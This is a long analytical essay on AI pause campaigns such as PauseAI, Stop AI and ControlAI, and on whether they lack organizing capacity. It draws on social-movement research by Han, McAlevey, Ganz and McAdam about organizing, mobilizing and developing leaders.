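# Organizing and mobilizing in online movements: the case of AI pause campaigns

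## The AI pause campaigns and the argument that they lack capacity

An AI pause is a halt to the development of more capable general-purpose AI, usually proposed as a binding international treaty. Since 2023 a handful of groups, most of them in the United States and Europe, have campaigned for such a halt or something close to it. They collect signatures, march on company offices, lobby legislators and buy advertising, and one group deliberately breaks the law.

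Researchers on social movements distinguish organizing from mobilizing. Organizing means developing members' skills, relationships and responsibility so that they can lead others. Mobilizing means getting people who already agree to take a particular action, usually in the largest possible number. Researchers who study movements that recruit and coordinate mainly online have usually found that these movements grow fast but are poor at making decisions and at lasting. The capacity-deficit argument against the pause campaigns combines these two lines of research. It holds that because the campaigns grew online and relied on actions that take little effort, they lack leaders, a way of making decisions and the ability to last.

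### The campaigns

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 2014, popularized the idea of a pause in March 2023 with an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No major laboratory stopped. In October 2025 the institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which opposes building AI that far outperforms humans until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signers, along with Prince Harry and former US national security advisor Susan Rice. Another prominent supporter, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the group was not asking for "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only for adequate safety measures.

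PauseAI took its name from the 2023 letter. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first action, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and a year later it coordinated protests in thirteen countries. It wants all work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, to stop worldwide until developers can do it safely and under democratic control. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes two routes to that. Governments could sign a treaty, as they did against blinding laser weapons, or the chip supply chain could stop at one of its narrow points. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used for training, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC relies on ASML's machines, so a halt at any of the three would halt the industry. PauseAI's volunteers protest, write to and meet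 politicians, and give talks. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that the Future of Life Institute is now the group's largest single funder.

PauseAI consists of one international body and several national ones with their own legal status and strategy. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare, leads PauseAI US. She founded it after the 2023 letter because, as she writes in the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, she saw an approach that nobody was trying. PauseAI US wants an international treaty to pause frontier development until representative oversight is in place. Its main methods are petitions, demonstrations and grassroots lobbying, in which volunteers rather than professionals press legislators.

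Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after being active in PauseAI. They wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI rejects; "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Stop AI wants a permanent government ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as smarter-than-human AI, rather than a pause. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) likens its approach to that of the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. In February 2025 police arrested three of its protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025, and in April 2026 it had five co-leaders.

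Stop the AI Race is a series of marches more than a membership group. Its organizer, the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi, led the first past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. Its demand is narrower than PauseAI's and has a different target. Stop the AI Race asks the chief executive of every top AI company to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other lab does the same. In September 2026, Trazzi called a march to ask San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city (Trazzi, 2026, *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*).

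ControlAI, founded in 2023, is the most professional of the groups and holds no demonstrations. It grew out of Conjecture, an AI startup, and campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligence. It does this by advertising (it once hired a blimp to fly over an AI summit) and lobbying legislators. According to Transformer, ControlAI's most notable achievement was persuading members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on AI's extinction risk.

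Irreplaceable, the newest of the large campaigns, launched in the United States in August 2026. Its three demands are "a say" (the public decides how and where AI gets used), "a stake" (an economy that works for everyone) and "a slowdown" (preventing AI systems that pose existential risks to humans and the planet). Only the slowdown resembles a pause, and the other two let the group recruit people who are angry about layoffs or electricity bills and have never thought about extinction. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets an unusually explicit timetable: build a base in 2026, assemble a coalition in 2027, make AI an election issue in 2028, push a new president and Congress to legislate in 2029, and have binding rules in law by 1 January 2030. The group's first big actions were a "Freeze AI Now" petition and a national walkout called for 20 October 2026. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists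 eighteen partner organizations, including National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race.

The smaller groups include Humans in Control, an American grassroots organization that also backed the walkout. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org, has been its executive director since August 2026. Evitable, which the AI researcher David Krueger founded in 2025, aims to inform the public about large-scale risks from AI and organize people around them. The groups quarrel over tactics, but they also sign the same texts. In March 2026 PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, as did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Institute for Family Studies.

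### Broad concern, few participants

These campaigns have many potential supporters. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), based on interviews with 2,140 American adults in late September, found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. This concern was more common among Democrats (76 percent), but a majority of Republicans (54 percent) shared it. Eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

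Hardly any of these people do anything about it. Thirteen groups backed Trazzi's San Francisco march in July 2026, and a few days beforehand he expected about 200 people to attend.

Part of the gap comes from what the questions measure. People can think that AI is moving too fast without wanting a treaty to stop it, and respondents can call any number of aims very important. Asking for their top two issues forces them to choose. The Argument, an American magazine, reported that only 6 percent of voters named AI in answer to that question, and that a quarter of voters thought humanity could go extinct but did not rank AI as an important issue. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters who do not see AI's effects in their own lives. The growth of local campaigns against data centers, which Transformer also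 describes, fits their explanation, since people can see a data center from the road.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, offers a similar diagnosis in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026). He writes that large majorities already want AI developed more carefully, but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them". PauseAI also says that it doesn't lack public support. It blames the race between companies and between countries, a lack of urgency, and people's difficulty in taking in how bad things could get.

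All of those causes lie outside the campaigns, and they may well be enough to explain why so few people march. But a large part of a movement's purpose is to turn an issue people worry about into one they vote on, so it is fair to ask whether the campaigns are organized to do that.

### Base, constituency, leader, capacity

Four terms help in asking that question. They are easy to run together, and campaigners often do.

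A group's base is the people it can count on to act, who are far fewer than the people who agree with it. Idealist's *PauseAI US*, the group's entry in a directory of nonprofits, describes its people as "all belonging to the 70% of Americans who want to Pause AI". Whatever the right percentage, nearly all of those Americans have never heard from PauseAI US, and it cannot count on them to act. The people on an email list only become part of the base once the group knows which of them turn up.

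A constituency is an organized public that politicians can see, count and expect to remember an issue at elections. Irreplaceable hopes to have one by 2028 and wants every politician to endorse its three demands that year in return for the movement's support. There seems to be room for one, since 39 percent of the adults AP-NORC interviewed trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. But politicians have no reason to fear 64 percent of the public if those people will vote on other issues.

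A leader is a member who takes responsibility for getting others to act, with or without a title. Laiba Rehman, whom Ginnia Cheng interviewed for Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, is a fair example. She put her astrophysics studies at the University of Leicester on hold and volunteers for PauseAI, where she has handed out leaflets, given talks and run media campaigns. When a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could wipe out humanity, she helped to organize an emergency protest. She is a leader in this sense because she helped to organize the protest; someone who gave up as much but only attended would be a committed participant.

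Capacity is a movement's ability to do things such as change the public conversation, cause disruption, or win elections and get laws passed. A group can have a lot of one capacity and none of another. Three people were enough to block OpenAI's doors, but unseating a member of Congress takes thousands of people working across a district for months.

### The capacity-deficit argument

In these terms the argument has four premises.

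1. Low-cost participation, such as signing a petition, sending a ready-made email or joining a chat server, does not by itself produce leaders.
2. Movements that grow quickly online skip the work that teaches people to decide together and to persist.
3. AI pause groups grew online and rely on low-cost participation.
4. Winning a pause, and keeping it, needs leaders, decisions and persistence.

The conclusion is that AI pause groups are badly equipped for their aim.

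The claim about low-effort participation draws on the political scientist Hahrie Han and the union organizer Jane McAlevey, and the claim about fast growth draws on the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. If petitions and emails don't develop leaders, and the pause groups offer their supporters little else to do, the groups will be short of leaders. If growing online lets a movement expand without practice in making decisions and persisting, and the pause groups grew that way, they will be weak at both. Such weaknesses matter more for a pause than for many other causes. PauseAI holds that companies and countries have strong incentives to race, and those incentives would remain after a treaty came into force, so somebody would have to keep defending it for years.

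The argument that the campaigns lack capacity does not predict that they will fail. A movement with little capacity can still win if a disaster creates pressure for its demands, and one with more capacity can lose to richer opponents. The argument is also consistent with petitions having other uses, such as showing a legislator that an issue exists.

Each premise has opponents. Wiblin would object to drawing too sharp a line between easy acts and serious ones. He thinks that telling friends candidly about one's fears may lead one of them to take up the cause full time, in which case small acts do help produce leaders, though slowly and out of sight. The political scientists W. Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg argue that in fast-growing movements, personal sharing over digital networks can do much of the coordinating that formal organizations used to do, so a movement without members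 is not necessarily disorganized.

The pause groups dispute this description of how they work. PauseAI calls local organizing "the heart and soul" of its movement and has written a guide to it, which covers recruiting volunteers, staging events and building coalitions. PauseAI US has advertised for volunteers to run local groups for five to ten hours a week, a substantial commitment, and PauseAI UK ran two days of training workshops in Brussels in February 2026. The guide and the advertisement are evidence of what the groups intend, but not of how many leaders they have produced.

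ControlAI's strategy of going directly to legislators challenges the idea that a pause needs a broad layer of leaders. Others expect events to change public opinion. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make voters care about AI, and Wiblin expects future incidents to cause sudden jumps in concern.

There is also a dispute about time, which would remain even if everyone accepted all four premises. Irreplaceable has given itself until 2030. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026), Vael Gates, the founder of Humans in Control, writes that the window for slowing AI down is probably short and that new money would be useful "in terms of weeks, not months". Gates is not sceptical of grassroots campaigning but accepts that it takes time. A campaigner who agrees that the window is probably short and that campaigning takes time could accept that the pause groups lack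 leaders and still doubt that there is time to develop them.

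## What organizing and mobilizing mean

In everyday speech, anyone who calls a meeting or hires the buses for a march is organizing. Hahrie Han and Jane McAlevey, who argue that participation that takes little effort does not produce leaders, use the word more narrowly. They agree on much, but a group that is organizing by Han's definition may only be mobilizing by McAlevey's.

### Han's three types of local association

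Han wrote *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014) after observing twelve local chapters of two American associations, one for environmentalists and one for doctors, for two years. She wanted to know why some chapters got far more people involved than others working on the same issue in similar places. In Scholars Strategy Network's *Series on How Organizations Develop Activists* (2015), the organizer Joy Cushman quotes Han as saying that mobilizing strategies are "intended to activate people already motivated for action", while organizing strategies are meant to prepare people to do more later and to lead.

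Han sorts chapters by how they try to gain power. She told Good Authority, a political science site, that lone wolves rely on information, while mobilizers and organizers rely on people. The types differ in whom they recruit and what happens to those people afterwards.

| | Lone wolf | Mobilizer | Organizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits | Hardly anyone; a committed person takes up the issue | As many people as possible who already agree | Supporters, and among them people who might lead |
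| Asks them for | Research, legal briefs, personal lobbying | One easy act, such as signing, phoning or turning up | Planning events, recruiting others, answering for a result |
| Divides the work | Not at all; each person works alone | Core members or staff design the action and volunteers carry it out | Among teams whose members depend on each other |
| Who decides | The person doing the work | Core members or staff | The group sets the goal and volunteers choose how to reach it |

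Cushman reduces the distinction to two choices: whether to involve other people and whether to invest in their development. An organizer does both, a mobilizer only involves them, and a lone wolf does neither. Few groups stick to one of these approaches. Martin points out in *Building activism* that they are ideal types, simplified models that real groups match only in part.

Han calls mobilizing transactional because the group offers supporters an easy way to act, and taking it leaves them much as they were before. She calls organizing transformational because it tries to change what people want to do and are able to do. Her clearest example, from Scholars Strategy Network's *Organizing for Leadership*, concerns two environmental groups that both wanted supporters to write to newspapers. One built a template, so that supporters only had to enter their names, pick a local paper from a list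 and click. The other emailed its supporters to ask who was interested, then paired each volunteer with someone else in the same community to write a letter together. The template presumably produced more letters for the effort, but the pairing also gave people experience of working together, and they might do so again.

Transactional mobilizing can be useful. The political scientist David Karpf observes in the Scholars Strategy Network series that a campaign sometimes needs many people to do one simple thing, and that organizers find it hard to recruit leaders without a large list of supporters to start from.

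Organizers also let volunteers decide how to pursue the group's goals, which Han calls strategic autonomy. *What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups* reproduces Han's interview with Penny, from a chapter with low participation, who said that a staff member told activists what to do "so that it's easy for them". The staff member meant well, but people learn to lead by working out what to do themselves. Cushman calls low expectations patronizing, particularly when college-educated organizers assume that low-wage workers are too busy for anything difficult.

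An Australian election campaign shows how much autonomy volunteers can have. In 2013 a group called Voice for Indi set out to unseat the member of parliament for Indi, a rural district. It began with about fifty kitchen-table conversations, which drew almost 500 residents. According to Commons Library, volunteers had to sign a statement of values and could then do more or less what they liked. Some of them heard that a local florist was struggling, so they raised $200, bought hundreds of flowers and gave them to old people. The group's candidate won the seat, though it is hard to say how many votes the flowers gained. Han usually has a more limited autonomy in mind, since the organizing chapters she studied trained and coached volunteers as well as trusting them.

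### McAlevey's three approaches

McAlevey compares advocacy, mobilizing and organizing in *No Shortcuts* (2016). She spent much of her career running union campaigns, many of them in hospitals, and cared above all about winning against employers who fight back.

In advocacy, lawyers, pollsters, researchers and communications firms run the campaign. McAlevey granted that advocacy had forced carmakers to install seatbelts, but she thought it could not seriously threaten powerful people because it doesn't use the one advantage ordinary people have over them, their numbers. Mobilizing does bring out large numbers of people, but in her account the same committed activists come to every rally, and professional staff choose the goal and the message without them.

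In *Jane McAlevey on How To Organize for Power* (Current Affairs, 2019), McAlevey explained how mobilizing can look like progress. A group draws 300 people to a protest, then works harder on its social media and draws 4,000 to the next one, which feels wonderful. But if the organization has 100,000 people, it has turned out 4 percent of them and added nobody. Organizing would be a plan to grow from 100,000 people to a million.

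Growth on that scale means talking to people who do not yet agree. McAlevey said that in a hospital parking lot she did not need to spend time with the worker who ran up to her wearing a union button. She was looking for the one who had thrown a piece of paper at the organizers the week before, because that worker led the day shift. McAlevey called such people organic leaders. Their co-workers already trust and follow them, but they rarely hold a title and may well oppose the union at first. *Passing the structure test* (House and Gray, 2026) explains how organizers try to win them over. Organic leaders are often good workers whom management likes, so they may be able to protect their own pay. Organizers therefore start with what these leaders cannot get by themselves, such as minimum staffing levels or smaller classes.

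An organizer can mistake a loud worker for an influential one, so McAlevey used structure tests, small collective actions that measure how many people a group's leaders can get to take part. Her standard example is a hospital with 1,000 nurses. The organizers write a petition of a couple of sentences, which nurses must sign and pass on by hand, knowing their managers will see it. They aim for 950 signatures. Because signing is a little frightening, a supposed leader who gets her whole unit to sign has shown that people follow her. If she comes back with three names, the organizers have picked the wrong person. The first petition might take seven weeks, and the organizers repeat the exercise until the nurses can do it in three days. Later tests ask people to take bigger risks, up to a strike. Los Angeles teachers ran eight tests over three years before their strike.

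The count is only useful as a share of everyone the group is trying to reach. If 35 percent of the nurses vote and 98 percent of them back a strike, only about a third of the workforce has voted for it. McAlevey wanted at least 90 percent to vote and 90 percent of those to vote yes, which comes to 81 percent of the workforce. She also distinguished structure tests from opinion polls. She told The Nation that answering a pollster at the kitchen table carries no risk, so it is a poor guide to what people will do when they have something to lose.

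A workplace has a list of everyone in it, and a church more or less does too. Most issue campaigns don't. McAlevey called these campaigns, including environmental and other single-issue groups, self-selecting because people join them when they already care. She advised organizers without a workplace to create the denominator themselves, meaning the full list of people to be organized. For example, someone organizing home care workers could take a county or a political precinct and work out who is in it.

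Critics whom House and Gray discuss dispute whether workers really make the decisions under this model. They call it top-down because paid staff know the method, do much of the research and teach everybody else. They also say that union officials who dislike strikes can use the lack of a supermajority as an excuse not to strike, and some critics would rather rely on a committed minority whose actions inspire other workers. House and Gray reply that workers who learn the method can train others, and that McAlevey wanted the majority to help plan the campaign as well as take part in it. This is a good answer for unions where workers do both, but not for unions that have adopted McAlevey's vocabulary and left the staff in charge.

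### Where Han and McAlevey differ

The most active chapters Han studied both organized and mobilized. They mobilized to reach many people, developed some of them into leaders, and relied on those leaders to reach more. Han does not rank organizing above mobilizing, whereas McAlevey ranked organizing first and treated mobilizing as a tactic for groups that have already organized.

In practice the gap is narrower than the ranking suggests. McAlevey told Current Affairs that she objected to mobilizing only when a group did nothing else. Han worries that groups neglect organizing because mobilizing is easier and shows results sooner. Money also pushes groups away from organizing. Karpf recalls a popular Sierra Club program that paid for organizers at twenty sites. The club shut it down after a few years because the big donors it depended on did not share the enthusiasm.

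Han and McAlevey disagree more seriously about whom to develop. Han describes a doctor she calls Dale, who volunteered at a phone bank. Other leaders then asked him to run one himself and coached him through it, which counts as organizing by Han's definition. McAlevey would have asked whether other doctors listen to Dale. In her terms he was an activist, because he came forward out of concern he already had. She thought it more fruitful to train people who already had followers than to train whoever volunteered. She also remarked that Han had studied self-selecting groups in which class was not a central issue. Han has acknowledged that most of the people in her study were white and middle or upper class, and that how far her findings apply to others remains an open question.

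Han likes to cite research by the sociologist Ziad Munson that makes self-selection look less limiting. Munson studied frontline activists in the American anti-abortion movement, including clinic protesters. About 47 percent were pro-choice or had no view on abortion when they joined. Some had just moved to a new town and wanted friends, and others had left a job to stay at home with their children. Being in the group changed their minds afterwards. So an issue group doesn't need to identify organic leaders before it can recruit people who don't agree with it, provided it offers them company as well as a cause.

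Han's definition is more useful for a single-issue campaign. Nearly everyone in such a campaign chose to join it, so most of the work of training them would not count as organizing by McAlevey's standard. Her question about people who do not yet agree is still a good one, but is better asked separately.

### Ganz's teams

Developing people one at a time is slow. Marshall Ganz, who worked for Cesar Chavez's United Farm Workers union and later taught at Harvard, proposes building teams that train other teams. BSC's *Structure*, a podcast episode in which Ganz explains his method, presents structure as the last of his five practices of organizing, after public storytelling, building relationships, strategy and action. An organizer brings a few people together, helps them agree on a purpose and divide up the roles, and coaches them until they can do the same with others.

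If every team starts two more, one team leads to two, then four, and the tenth round alone adds 1,024 new teams. But if the average team starts fewer than one, the chain eventually dies out, however good the first team was. Growth therefore depends on whether the people a team trains can train others.

Ganz helped train organizers for Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign, whose field operation Han and Elizabeth McKenna later studied. Most campaigns had relied on paid staff to phone voters and knock on doors. Obama's field organizers were supposed to find volunteers who would do this among their own neighbors, and to develop them as leaders. When the campaign wanted to hire Alex Waters, he protested that he was quadriplegic and could not dial a phone or even turn on the office lights. The campaign told him that his job would be to develop the people who made the calls. Han told the Scholars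 Strategy Network that Waters became, by the numbers, one of the campaign's most successful organizers.

In the 2012 campaign, 30,000 volunteers led 10,000 neighborhood teams, which brought in 2.2 million volunteers. With three leaders per team and about one for every 73 volunteers, the great majority of participants were not leaders, even in Han's best example of organizing. The leaders gave at least ten hours a week on average, and Han attributes their persistence to loyalty to one another and real responsibility. When one volunteer's husband was diagnosed with cancer, she thought about dropping out but did not want to let her team down, so the team moved its work to her house.

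The teams had a say in how to meet the campaign's goals but did not choose the candidate's policies. Ganz defines strategy as "turning what you have into what you need to get what you want". McAlevey liked the definition but asked who "you" was. She wanted nurses and school bus drivers to help make a campaign's strategy, alongside the people with titles. She also counted elections as mobilizing, because a campaign turns out voters it knows will say yes. She complained that presidential campaigns recruit huge numbers of people who then lose touch for three and a half years. Even a campaign that develops leaders very well can therefore fail to keep them.

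### Online or offline, large or small, radical or moderate

According to Han, both organizing and mobilizing can happen online or face to face, though people often equate organizing with meeting in person and mobilizing with screens. In the Scholars Strategy Network series, the sociologist Edward Walker highlights her point that people can do real organizing online. The paired letter-writers, for example, found each other through an email. Campaigns can also mobilize people in person. Tom Baker, a British campaigner, recalls in the same series that Jubilee 2000, which sought to cancel the debts of poor countries, spent more than two years collecting 22 million signatures, many of them at the back of churches and at street stalls. For the people who signed, this was a transaction, even if a pleasant conversation came with it. McAlevey was stricter than Han and kept email and social media out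 of her petitions, largely because she was testing whether a leader could persuade co-workers in person.

The size of a group also doesn't show whether it has been organized or mobilized. The Obama campaign organized on a vast scale, and McAlevey wanted nine in ten nurses to take part. Twenty people who come to every meeting and do what the chair tells them are mobilized, even though the group is small.

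Organizing is also distinct from radicalism. Occupy Wall Street was radical, but McAlevey told The Nation that a rally of the same predictable, lovely people was no threat to Wall Street. She also criticized the Fight for $15, a campaign for higher pay in fast food. At some of its strikes, she said, a single worker stood outside the restaurant with clergy and activists, which she called "pretend power". On the right, she credited the Christian Coalition and Phyllis Schlafly's campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment with building a grassroots base while progressives let theirs shrink. Han gives a similar example from the temperance movement. Frances Willard asked new supporters to give up alcohol and then shut down a local bar together before they could join the national movement. By then, they knew from experience what they could do as a group.

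### Three hard cases

Suppose 1,000 people use a group's online tool to email legislators, and staff later telephone some of them and coach ten until they can run local groups. The group has mobilized 1,000 people and organized ten. Noah Glusenkamp, who co-founded a campaign software company, recommends roughly this approach, in which online mobilizing supplies organizers with leads and the leaders they develop help to build the next list. According to Commons Library, mobilizers also coach, but they stick to technique, while organizers help people to think through what went well or badly and support them when it is hard. Someone who has learned to write a better email is still a participant until she takes on the job of getting others to write, which makes her a leader.

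When a march's stewards run their own teams, the march is mobilizing for most marchers, who come, walk and go home, but it can be organizing for the stewards. A steward who recruited and trained her team, and worked out with it how to look after a stretch of the route, has led people and could do so again. This still counts as organizing if the team breaks up afterwards. But anyone could have replaced a steward who was just handed a vest and instructions that morning. Two of Han's high-participation chapters put activists into teams with a definite goal and an end date, and those teams gave people a clearer sense of purpose than standing committees, where activists could languish for years.

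A volunteer who spends thirty hours a week alone writing briefings for legislators is a lone wolf. She is committed, but her work doesn't make anyone else more capable. The case is less clear if she writes a training manual that other people use. The manual may help an organizer a great deal, but somebody still has to find people to read it, give them responsibility and stay in touch while they learn. The definitions only describe how a group works, not which approach gets results, and one expert may do more to change a bill than a team of beginners.

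### Tests for any group

Han defines organizing and mobilizing by what a group intends, but Karpf notes that every political organization says it values organizing, whether or not it does any. An outsider therefore has to judge a group by what its members do. The questions below apply Han's definitions to things a volunteer could report or a group could count.

1. If a particular volunteer stayed at home, would anyone have to change the plan? Han suggests that people ask themselves this before they join a group, to find out whether they would be an interchangeable cog.
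2. Who decided what form the last event would take, and did the volunteers who ran it have a say?
3. How many people who only signed or attended something a year ago now recruit others or run something?
4. Have any of these people trained somebody else who now leads?
5. Did most people at the last event come because someone they knew had asked them, or because they saw an announcement?
6. Does the group know how many people it is trying to reach, and has the share who act grown from one action to the next?
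7. How many active members disagreed with the group, or had no opinion, when they first met it? If the answer is none, the group may still be organizing by Han's definition, but McAlevey would say that it is only mobilizing.

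## Whether developing leaders increases participation

A group could train its members well and still attract fewer people than one that only circulates petitions. Han looked for evidence that organizing increases participation, first by comparing local chapters and then by running experiments. Other researchers have studied civil rights volunteers, Walmart workers and party canvassers. Together, these studies are good evidence that people participate more when they have ties to others who do. The evidence that training leaders increases participation is weaker, because almost all of it comes from comparing groups that chose to work differently.

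### Active and inactive chapters

For *How Organizations Develop Activists*, Han chose six pairs of chapters, three from each of two associations to which she gave the pseudonyms People for the Environment and the National Association of Doctors. The chapters in each pair worked on the same cause and had similar towns and members, but one got far more people to take part. Han told Good Authority that much of what affects participation is beyond an organization's control, and that she wanted to know whether its own behavior mattered. She hoped to rule out the other explanations by matching the chapters.

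The active and inactive chapters differed most in their social life. *What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups* reproduces passages of the book reporting that all three active environmental chapters held events that combined politics with socializing, such as dinners and bike rides, while none of the three inactive ones did. Two of the active chapters regularly held evenings where activists met to phone other activists. At the one Han watched, people spent the first 15 to 30 minutes chatting over snacks, and a man who finished his calls early stayed to support his friends. The inactive chapters preferred work that people could do alone, such as writing for the newsletter, posting on Facebook or researching a policy. Every chapter sent out online alerts, so the alerts cannot explain why only some chapters were active.

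Active chapters also asked volunteers to both plan and attend events. Han, quoted by Commons Library, explains that people who work together become committed to each other, while people who work alone have only the work itself to keep them interested. But she told Scholars Strategy Network that in groups that only organized, a few people did a great deal and hardly anyone else joined in.

Six pairs is a small sample. If three of the six environmental chapters held social events and the events had no effect on participation, those three chapters would still be the active ones one time in twenty by chance. Han also looked at many other practices, which makes a coincidence like this more likely. She relied on what leaders mentioned when she asked about their work, and she acknowledges that this is not a complete record of what their chapters did.

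It is also possible that participation came first. Han writes that the inactive chapters held fewer events partly because they could not get enough people to make a happy hour worthwhile. Joy Cushman, in the responses to Han's book (Stepick, Rule and colleagues, 2015), says that some leaders turned to organizing because they had more work than they could manage alone, and others because a change in the public mood had already brought them a surge of volunteers and money.

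Han (2013), in *Civic Associations and Political Activism in Health & Environmental Politics*, wrote that associations invest deeply in activists "only when they have to", which is when their strategy depends on reaching large numbers of people. But a chapter with that strategy would presumably recruit harder in every other way too, and this recruiting might explain its higher participation.

Han answers, in a passage that the organizer Vanessa Rule quotes in the same collection as Cushman's essay, that outside pressures did not guarantee that a chapter would organize, and that the experience and willingness of its core leaders also mattered. This is a good reason to think that chapters had a choice. It also suggests another possible cause of higher participation, because experienced leaders might coach their volunteers and, separately, be good at attracting participants.

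### Experiments with personal messages

Random assignment removes the doubt about whether leader development or participation came first. In *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (2016), Han reported three field experiments with an organization that campaigned for health care reform. They tested whether people do more for a group that acts as if it has a relationship with them.

*Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020) describes how Han divided the organization's 3,750 members into three groups and emailed all of them a request to sign a pledge. One group received a standard appeal about transforming patient care. For the second group, Han added a paragraph that thanked members for sharing their thoughts in the past and told them signing was a chance to stand up for their values. The third group's email repeated each member's words from an earlier survey. Of those who got the standard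 appeal, 3.7 percent signed, compared with 8.9 percent of the second group and 11.0 percent of the third.

Most of the gain therefore came from a paragraph that was the same for everyone who received it. If the groups were equal in size, quoting members' own words added only about 26 signatures, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even with the most effective email, 89 percent of recipients took no action.

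In the second experiment, the organization emailed new members to ask them to recruit three other people to sign a petition. Some of the emails mentioned that the recipient had just joined. Commons Library's *Hahrie Han on How Relationships Improve Mobilisation* reports that people who received those emails were three times as likely to recruit others.

The third experiment came closest to organizing. Callers phoned people who had attended a past event and invited them to another. Before inviting some of them, the callers asked what they had thought of the earlier event and what it had accomplished for them. Magee reports that 1.4 percent of those who got the ordinary call came to the next event, compared with 11.0 percent of those who had the longer conversation. Commons Library gives 12.5 and 42 percent for the same comparison.

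The two summaries evidently count different people. If the lower figures are shares of everyone on the call list and the higher ones are shares of those who spoke to a caller, then the callers reached about 11 percent of one group and 26 percent of the other. Part of the improvement in Magee's figures would then come from reaching more people. On either count, attendance at least tripled, which is a large effect for a phone call.

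An earlier experiment by Han suggests that liking the person who asks explains some of this. Her assistants stopped 166 pedestrians and asked them to support a clean water campaign. Some pedestrians heard only facts about pollution, and 49 percent of them donated. Others also heard the assistant's memories of learning to swim in a lake near home. In this second group, 68 percent donated, and people were more likely than those in the first to find the assistant likeable.

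None of these experiments tested the development of leaders. Han randomly varied what people read or heard, and a staff member could send the improved emails to thousands of supporters without meeting any of them. The reviewer for Commons Library worries that people will see such messages as tricks for raising response rates without creating relationships, and concedes that this is probably true. By Han's own definitions, most of what she tested was better mobilizing. An AI pause group could triple the response to its emails this way and have no more leaders than before, so a rising response rate doesn't show outsiders that the group is organizing.

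Each experiment also measured only one action, while Han's larger argument is about people who stay for years and take on more responsibility. Someone who signs because an email was friendly may never do anything else.

### Personal ties and conviction

In 1964 the civil rights movement recruited volunteers, many of them young white people from the North, to spend the summer registering Black voters in Mississippi. The project, called Freedom Summer, was dangerous, and many applicants never went. In a 1986 article, the sociologist Doug McAdam compared the applications of 720 people who went with those of 241 who withdrew, to learn what separated the two groups.

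Those who went belonged to more organizations than the no-shows, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and closer ties to other participants. McAdam writes in his later book, *Freedom Summer* (1988), that the volunteers "were not appreciably more committed" than the no-shows (quoted in Milan, *Activism and social linkages*). Both groups were committed, but the volunteers' ties left them better placed to act on that commitment.

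The comparison doesn't show that conviction is unimportant, because everyone in it had applied to spend a summer in Mississippi. They were all far more committed than the average student, so differences among them were likely to be small. In McAdam's model, strong beliefs dispose people to take part, and their organizations and friends then get them to go through with it. If the model applies to AI, these ties would help determine which of the very worried people turn up, but it would explain little about how others come to be worried.

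Having friends on the project could also be a sign that a student had thought harder about going before filling in the form. Nobody had assigned these friendships or trained the applicants to lead. Most of their ties presumably came from groups they had joined earlier for their own reasons.

What happened after Freedom Summer is more direct evidence on whether taking part changes people. *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties* (2008), a review of McAdam's book, reports that he followed both the volunteers and the no-shows and found the volunteers much more active in left-wing causes. Going to Mississippi predicted later activism better than any other factor in his analysis, including how many organizations a person had belonged to beforehand. That ranking somewhat overstates the trip's importance, because going was a yes-or-no measure, while the other factors were counted one organization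 or one contact at a time. Still, the no-shows are a useful comparison for anyone who doubts that undemanding participation produces activists, because they agreed with the cause and signed up but did not become as active as the people who went.

However, the no-shows had fewer ties to begin with and might have drifted away even if they had taken part. Even among the volunteers, those still active in the 1980s were the ones who had kept up their links with organizations and other activists, so one intense summer was apparently not enough to keep people active without those links.

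Social ties may also make people less inclined to leave the work to others. *Political Activists as Free-Riders* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with a major European party during a national election. The researchers told randomly selected canvassers how much canvassing their peers intended to do. When canvassers learned that their peers intended to do more than they had thought, they planned to do less themselves, and the party's smartphone app recorded that they did less. The effect was particularly large among supporters with weak social ties to the party. Announcing that thousands are coming to a march could therefore persuade some sympathizers that they aren't needed, especially if they know no one who is going.

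### Union drives

McAlevey's best-known evidence comes from unions such as the Los Angeles teachers, who ran eight structure tests before a strike. It is hard to tell how much the tests contributed, because a union that can get through eight of them must already have leaders whom teachers follow. The tests may have revealed the union's strength more than they created it. Judging their effect would also require knowing how many unions ran the same tests and failed.

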